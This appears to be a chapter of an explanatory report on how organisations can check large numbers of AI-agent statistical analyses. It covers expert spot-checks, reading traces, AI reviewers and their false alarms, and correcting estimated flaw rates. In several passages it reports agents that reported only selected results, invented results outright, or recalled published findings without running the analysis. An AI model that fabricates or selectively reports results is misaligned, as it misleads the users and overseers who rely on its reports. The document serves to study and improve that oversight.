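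Checking results properly took effort. When the agent's charts didn't show what one participant needed, they asked it to open the data in an image viewer, and got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. The participants who inspected results least closely also expected the most help from agents, though with ten people this is only suggestive. Hugie and colleagues did not audit whether the results were correct, so the study can't show how many errors the quick checks missed.

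*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, advises, "Verify, don't read." It recommends testing code on cases with known answers, comparing figures with the raw data, and looking for omissions, such as records the agent silently dropped or a confounder it never mentioned.

### Why single reports cannot reveal selection

Even an expert who reads every report perfectly can miss the most important problem, selective reporting. Suppose the retailer's agents test 1,000 promotions, none of which has any effect. With valid two-sided tests at the 0.05 level, about 25 will show a significant increase in sales by chance. If the agents report only those 25 to the manager, a statistician could rerun every reported analysis and find no mistake in the data, models or code, even though all 25 conclusions would be false.

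The evidence of the problem is in the 975 analyses that nobody reported. Likewise, when one agent tries 100 specifications and reports one, the evidence is in the other 99. The experts who reviewed the work of Miao and colleagues saw the chosen specification but none of the others, so they could judge only whether it was defensible. In the formula, their sensitivity to selection was close to zero, and more reviewers or a larger sample would not have raised it.

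To detect selection, a statistician needs either a record of what the agents tried or a set of alternative analyses to compare with the reported one.

### Where to spend the hours

The quickest check comes before the agent starts. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) recommends plotting the raw data to see whether they meet the method's requirements. For example, difference-in-differences, a common method, compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. It assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the treatment. If the retailer plots weekly sales for shops with and without a promotion, it can see whether sales at the promoted shops were already growing faster before the promotion began. The plot takes a few minutes and can rule out a whole class of analyses.

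**Sampling by risk** means checking more of the analyses that are most likely to be flawed or would do the most harm if they were. Suppose 500 of the retailer's 10,000 analyses are risky, for example because they use observational data or join several files, and 10 percent of them are flawed. Of the other 9,500, 1 percent are flawed. A random sample of 100 would contain one or two flawed analyses on average. A sample of 70 risky analyses and 30 others would contain about seven.

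If the statistician finds seven flaws among the 70 risky analyses and none among the 30 ordinary ones, she must weight each group by its share of the collection. Her estimate of the overall flaw rate is then 0.05 × 10 percent + 0.95 × 0, or 0.5 percent, rather than 7 percent. But after only 30 clean checks, the flaw rate among the ordinary analyses could still be nearly 10 percent, which is about 900 of them. Targeting risky analyses finds more errors to fix but gives a weaker guarantee about the rest. She should always keep some random checks, because her idea of what is risky may be wrong.

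How much to check depends on the stakes as well as the flaw rate. A 2 percent chance of error in a £1 million decision is an expected loss of £20,000, while a 20 percent chance in a £10,000 decision is an expected loss of only £2,000. The retailer should check every analysis behind its largest decisions and sample the rest.

**Checking shared code once** covers many analyses. If 6,000 of the analyses load sales data through the same script, about 60 reports in a random sample of 100 would depend on that script, but reviewers might never read it. One careful review of the script, plus tests on data with known answers, checks that step for all 6,000 until the script changes.

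A fault in one analysis can show where to look in others. *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026) describes checks on 100 AI analyses of materials that turn heat into electricity. The checkers found a data problem while tracing one answer, then compared the target variables of all 12 related analyses with the source data. They also ran some simple checks on every item instead of a sample, with AI coding assistants doing much of the work. They recorded who had performed each check and whether anyone had independently confirmed it.

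Experts can catch more kinds of flaw if they sample traces instead of reports. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents wrote confident reports whose results were entirely invented. Others recalled the published red-card findings from training instead of analysing the data. A report based on recalled findings could give the right answer, and only the trace would show that the agent had never run the analysis.

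The best measurement of how much logs and code help comes from an AI checker rather than people. When Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for selective reporting, it flagged 32 percent of flawed projects and 25 percent of sound ones from the paper alone, so a flag did little to distinguish them. With the logs and code, it flagged 67 percent of flawed projects and 27 percent of sound ones. If human experts had the same sensitivity, finding no problems in 100 traces would put an upper bound of 4.5 percent on the share of flawed projects. Traces are long, but a program can count the tests and extract the line of code that fits each model, so the expert only has to judge the choices.

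In an **independent reanalysis**, an expert gets the question and the data but not the agent's answer, so the answer can't influence them. This is the most thorough check on whether the model suits the data, and the slowest. Careful human analysts often disagree, so a different result doesn't prove there was an error, and someone has to find out which choice caused the difference. Reanalysis also can't expose a result that is due to chance, which only new data would correct. The 25 promotions would probably look effective to a second analyst too, because the same chance pattern is still in the data.

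The table compares the expert time for the retailer's 10,000 analyses. It assumes 20 minutes for a report, one hour for a trace, eight hours for a reanalysis, and a reading speed of 200 lines of code an hour. The figure for a report is slightly higher than in the study by Gu and colleagues. The other three are rough guesses, and an organisation should replace them with its own.

| Check | Expert time | Main benefit | Main gap |
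|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random reports | 33 hours | A bound on flaws visible in reports | Selection and most coding errors |
| 70 risky reports and 30 others | 33 hours, plus time to define risk | More flaws found per hour | A weaker bound for ordinary analyses |
| One shared script of 1,500 lines | 7.5 hours per version | Covers every analysis that uses it | Choices made in individual analyses |
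| 100 random traces | 100 hours | Invented results and unreported tests | Tests run in other sessions |
| 20 reanalyses | 160 hours | Unsuitable models and fragile conclusions | Lucky results selected from many questions |

With 100 hours, the retailer could review the shared script, read 30 random traces and 30 risky ones, and reanalyse the data behind its four largest decisions. This would probably find many errors. But even if all 30 random traces were clean, the upper bound on the error rate for the whole collection would be about 15 percent, assuming a sensitivity of 67 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take about 450 clean traces, or roughly 450 hours of expert time.

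## Can AI reviewers do the checking that experts cannot?

An AI reviewer is a language model asked to find errors in an analysis or judge whether it is valid. Unlike the retailer's statistician, it can read all 10,000 analyses. One strong reviewer in the test below cost about 30 cents per paper, so reading all of them would cost about $3,000, as much as 30 hours of an expert's time.

Judging a reviewer requires measuring both its sensitivity, the share of flawed analyses it catches, and its specificity, the share of sound analyses it passes. Most published tests do not measure specificity.

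### What reviewers catch when the errors are planted

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the altered papers to AI reviewers between March and June 2026. The models caught nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. The best reviewer, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100. The commercial service Refine.ink caught 57 at about $50 per paper, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and Reviewer3, another commercial service, caught the fewest at 30.

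Together, the systems caught 93 errors and missed seven, all of them omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's preregistration details and its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. No reviewer asked about either, although readers need both to judge whether the researchers reported selectively.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, and the rest could be duplicates, identify real faults in the original papers, or be wrong. The eleven systems in the published ranking made about 3,600 comments in total, or 364 per paper. Pooling reviewers therefore catches more errors but also produces more comments to check, which the score of 93 does not take into account.

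A larger test gave similar results. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The best system, OpenAIReview running GPT-5.5, caught 71.6 percent of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3 percent. The best system caught 85 percent of flaws in experiments and analyses, such as reversed causality or p-hacking, but only 47 percent of small changes to formulas and numbers. These figures may be too high, because a language model chose and wrote the errors, and other language models may easily notice such errors.

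This test did not measure false alarms either, but the researchers also ran OpenAIReview as a public service, with Claude Opus 4.6. Users voted on only 2.5 percent of its comments and disliked 283. The most common reason for a dislike, given for 39 percent of them, was that the comment described a problem that did not exist.

### How often reviewers flag sound work

Some studies of false alarms measure the share of a reviewer's comments that are wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had nine systems review unaltered papers and found that this share was usually below 10 percent, though it reached 22.7 percent for one system on machine-learning papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 82 to 86 percent of the AI reviewers' criticisms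 correct, compared with 92 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79 percent for the worst.

The share of sound analyses that receive a false objection can be much larger than the share of comments that are wrong. If a reviewer makes five comments on each analysis and each comment has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, 41 percent of sound analyses will receive at least one false objection.

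Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, measured false alarms directly. They wrote 48 pairs of backtests that differed in only one detail, which made one of each pair flawed. The flaws included look-ahead leakage, the omission of failed companies and p-hacked trading rules. The table shows results for backtests presented as code.

| Reviewer and prompt | Flawed backtests caught, of 48 | Sound backtests flagged, of 48 |
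|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no list of flaws | 35 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, list of flaws | 48 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, list and a warning that sound backtests are common | 48 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, list and warning | 42 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, list and warning | 48 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini, list and warning | 48 | 38 |

Three of the four models caught every flawed backtest under the last prompt, so they would have tied on sensitivity alone. GPT-4o mini caught them all by flagging almost everything. In many of the false alarms, the reviewer cited a safeguard as the fault. In one case, a reviewer cited the line that set realistic trading costs as evidence that the costs were unrealistic.

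Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. When the prompt called DeepSeek a "skeptical reviewer" instead of an auditor, it wrongly flagged 5 of the 48 sound backtests, up from none. It had already caught every flawed one, so the new wording could not improve detection. This fits the earlier finding that asking for harsh criticism makes a model treat real effects as doubtful.

DeepSeek's perfect score is less reassuring for a large collection. It raised no false alarms on 48 sound backtests, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 7.4 percent. If 200 of the retailer's 10,000 analyses are flawed, that rate would produce about 725 false alarms, more than three for every flawed analysis. The backtests were also short artificial examples, and half of them were sound, so the warning in the prompt was true. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger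 ones may do better.

A measured false-alarm rate is accurate only if the examples labelled sound are in fact sound. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers rejected 10.6 percent of programs labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0 percent when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. In a set with rechecked labels, the rates were lower, at 3.7 and 5.9 percent, because many of the rejected programs had been wrongly labelled correct.

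### When the analyst and the reviewer share blind spots

Planted errors also differ from an agent's own errors in a way that makes a reviewer running on the same model look better than it is. Suppose an agent is about to make 200 errors. On rereading, its model detects 90 percent of one half, which are errors such as using the wrong column, and 10 percent of the other half, which are errors such as controlling for a variable that the treatment affects. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, the model's sensitivity would be 50 percent.

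But the agent rereads its own work before handing it over, which removes 90 of the 100 obvious errors and 10 of the 100 subtle ones. If the same model then reviews the result, it catches 9 of the 10 obvious errors left and 9 of the 90 subtle ones, or 18 percent of what remains. An unrelated reviewer that notices half of each kind would score the same as this model on planted errors, but would catch 50 of the 100 errors that remain.

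Shared blind spots limit the gain from adding a second AI reviewer, as they do with human reviewers. If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of flawed analyses and their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of flawed analyses get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5 percent.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, provides real data for this calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors. A new session of the same model caught 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4 caught 64. Together they caught 85 (56.7 percent), and both missed the other 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. These counts give a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

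Two Claude reviews caught only 64 errors, so replacing one with a GPT-5.4 review helped, but that may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Of the 145 errors for which Song could compare the two pairs, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76 and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference that chance could easily explain. Song also used a program to match comments to errors by location and keywords, so some matches may be wrong.

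AI reviewers overlap in their criticisms more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. About 21 percent of the pairs made the same point when both reviewers were AI, against about 3 percent when both were human. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviewers made about four criticisms each and the humans about nine. Two reviewers who share two points match on 2 of 16 possible pairs if each lists four criticisms, but on 2 of 81 if each lists nine.

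A second reviewer adds even less if it sees the first one's verdict. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) found that an AI auditor that knew there might be no defect blamed someone in 62.6 percent of sound cases where another agent had raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4 percent of cases with a real defect. Reviewers should therefore work separately, and someone should combine their verdicts afterwards.

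### Impossible numbers in a credible report

A reviewer may be able to detect an error and still fail to act on it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, one source described a sensible method but reported an impossible result. For example, it reported 75 percent from a sample of 2,400, with a 95 percent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, when the interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

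When the models reviewed that claim alone, each identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time, but in the chat they mostly ignored it. Adding valid statistics to a description of the method made a source more influential. Across the three topics tested, adding impossible statistics had about 74 percent of that effect. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 15 percent of its recorded reasoning, but still endorsed the source in about two thirds of those cases.

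The success on single claims is also less impressive because all six models criticised every valid claim too. Pradhan and Goley then tried a checklist of the exact calculations to make. They measured each source's influence from 0, when the model ignored it, to 1, when the model adopted its estimate. The checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. For Qwen 32B, it increased the influence of both.

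Prompting reduced the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 by 0.22 and that of valid ones by only 0.04, so the paper's conclusion that prompting produces general scepticism instead of discernment is too strong for this model. The models were combining sources rather than reviewing a report, so a dedicated reviewer may do better. Still, a script can calculate the right width from the sample size every time, so there is little reason to leave this check to a prompt.

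### Rejecting bad results without losing good ones

Even an imperfect AI reviewer can save experts time by filtering what they read. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider searches in which valid results are rare. One-sided verification means rejecting as many invalid results as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of valid ones, such as 5 percent. The share is capped because a rejected discovery may be lost for good, whereas an invalid result that passes wastes only an expert's time.

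Let v be the share of results that are valid, r the share of invalid results that the reviewer rejects, and w the share of valid results that it rejects. For each valid result that passes, an expert has to read this many results on average:

1 + (1 − v)(1 − r) / (v(1 − w))

Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 explanations for a fall in sales, and 50 of them are valid. An expert who reads them all reads 20 explanations for each valid one. If an AI reviewer first rejects 60 percent of the invalid explanations and 5 percent of the valid ones, the expert reads 9 for each valid one. If it rejects 90 percent of the invalid ones and still only 5 percent of the valid ones, the expert reads 3. Accuracy would be a poor measure of the reviewer, because one that rejected all 1,000 explanations would be right 95 percent of the time.

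One way to build such a filter is to ask a model for many verdicts and reject a result when enough are negative, but the gains from extra votes soon level off. Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, instead splits the work into two steps. The first searches the whole solution, and then smaller pieces of it, for possible errors. The second decides whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the result, which is easier than finding an error from scratch. *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked published AI papers in a similar way, using GPT-5 to list mistakes and then recheck each one to remove false alarms.

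Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on mathematics problems with known solutions. With a 5 percent cap, the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 38 percent of invalid solutions to competition problems by voting, 70 percent with OSVerify, and 90 percent after extra training for the second step. On research-level problems, it rejected 36, 58 and 62 percent.

This method is harder to apply to statistics. The researchers used the benchmarks' known answers to find the threshold that met the cap, but an organisation with new analyses has no such answers. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, the reviewer would have to accept all of about 60 analyses known to be sound before the organisation could conclude that it rejects fewer than 5 percent of sound work. Experts also disagree more about whether a statistical analysis is valid than mathematicians do about a proof.

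The method also assumes that an expert reads everything that passes. Even with 90 percent of the invalid explanations rejected, 95 invalid ones pass along with 47 or 48 valid ones, so a manager who acted on them directly would be wrong two times in three. Someone who plans to act without further review should apply the cap to flawed analyses that pass.

### Estimating the true rate from a fallible reviewer

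A reviewer that makes mistakes can still help estimate how many analyses are flawed, provided that experts measure those mistakes. Flags come from two sources, flawed analyses that the reviewer catches and sound ones that it flags wrongly:

flagged share = flaw rate × sensitivity + (1 − flaw rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the flaw rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for diagnostic and screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models:

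flaw rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20 percent of the retailer's analyses, the flaw rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1/0.6, or 16.7 percent. Of the 2,000 flagged analyses, about 1,167 are flawed and 833 are sound. Another 500 flawed analyses are among the 8,000 that passed. The correction estimates these totals but doesn't identify which analyses are flawed.

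The sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for their uncertainty. If the two figures come from 100 flawed and 100 sound analyses, the margin of error around 16.7 percent is about 8.6 percentage points. Having the reviewer read more analyses would hardly reduce it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from those 200 known cases.

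If experts had checked 200 random analyses without any AI, the margin would have been about 5.2 points, so this reviewer made the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues calculate that a reviewer with equal sensitivity and specificity helps only if both exceed about 85 percent, even in the most favourable case, where half of the items are flawed. If one in six is flawed, both must exceed about 90 percent. None of the seven models they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was accurate enough to help, though GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark. The correction is more attractive when an organisation can measure the reviewer's accuracy once and reuse the figures for later batches.

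The prediction-powered estimate uses the experts' time differently. Experts check a random sample that the AI reviewer has also read, and each verdict counts as 1 for flawed and 0 for sound:

flaw rate = reviewer's average over all analyses + average of (expert's verdict − reviewer's verdict) over the sample

Suppose the experts check 200 analyses. The reviewer missed 10 that the experts consider flawed and flagged 17 that they consider sound. The average difference is (10 − 17)/200, or −3.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 20 − 3.5 = 16.5 percent. With a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the reviewer is, though a bad reviewer makes it less precise.

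Here the margin of error is about 5.1 points, the same as for the experts alone. A refined version gives the reviewer less weight when it often disagrees with the experts, which reduces the margin to about 4.3 points, as good as 288 expert checks. The benefit depends heavily on the quality of the reviewer. One with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 98 percent would reduce the margin to 2.3 points even without the refinement, as good as 1,000 expert checks.

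As in any spot-check, the experts should not see the AI's verdicts before giving their own. Both methods treat the experts' verdicts as the truth, so the corrected estimate will leave out any kind of flaw that the experts overlook.

### When the corrections fail

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a reviewer that guesses. In the example, this divisor is 0.6, and overestimating the specificity by one point raises the estimated flaw rate by about 1.4 points. If the divisor were 0.1, the same mistake would raise the estimate by nearly 8 points. In the test of automated research described earlier, the divisor for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.48 when it had the papers, logs and code, but only 0.03 when it read the papers alone, which is too small for any correction to make those verdicts usable. If the retailer's reviewer flagged only 8 percent of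 analyses, the formula would give an impossible flaw rate of −3 percent, which suggests that the assumed false-alarm rate of 10 percent is too high.

A change in the kinds of error is harder to notice. Suppose a new version of the agent makes fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, so that the flaw rate stays at 16.7 percent but the reviewer's sensitivity falls from 0.7 to 0.35. The reviewer now flags 14.2 percent of analyses. Correcting this figure with the old sensitivity gives a flaw rate of 6.9 percent, so the agent appears to have improved greatly even though its flaw rate has not changed.

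The two methods respond differently to a change in the flaw rate. Suppose it rises to 30 percent while the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The reviewer flags 28 percent, and the Rogan–Gladen correction correctly gives 30 percent. A prediction-powered estimate that reuses the old difference of −3.5 points gives 24.5 percent, so that method needs a new expert sample for each batch.

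Comparisons between agents are especially unreliable. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two other models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In biology, applying the same correction to both models could reverse the result and produce a confidence interval that clearly favoured the wrong model. A retailer that wants to know which of two agents makes fewer errors should have experts check a sample from each.

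### Programs or AI reviewers?

When a program can test a property directly, it is usually a better choice than an AI reviewer. It gives the same answer each time, costs almost nothing to run and is unaffected by confident prose. In FinCosmos, an AI judge alone would have accepted 17 of the 150 sessions, but all 17 failed program checks. Cao and colleagues found that the judge agreed closely with two financial experts on the parts it graded. It missed these faults because they were in the data and trades, and did not show in the conversation or report.

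A program with a poor rule can still give wrong results, however. Ulesov and colleagues also tried a simple rule-based checker on their backtests. It caught a quarter of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged all 48 sound ones, because it reacted to phrases about trading costs and data splits that careful code also contains. The perturbation test for look-ahead leakage avoids this problem because it does not depend on the wording of the code.

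Programs can also help catch the omissions that every reviewer in Litvak's test missed. An organisation can have a program reject any analysis that does not state its exclusions or lacks the records listed earlier, such as the decision rule.

No simple rule can decide whether tutoring could have affected a control variable, or whether a sentence claims more than the estimand allows. An AI reviewer can raise such questions about every analysis, and its objections are more useful when each comes with a test. One reviewer in the study by Kim and colleagues suspected that a paper's code would fail on a certain kind of matrix, ran the calculation on such a matrix and reported the resulting error. This proved that the code could fail, but not that it had failed in the paper's own runs.

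The same approach works for statistical objections. If an AI reviewer reports that the t-test for the reading programme did not account for classrooms, the reviewer should also rerun the comparison on the 40 classroom averages. An expert would then only need to confirm that the authority assigned the programme by classroom.
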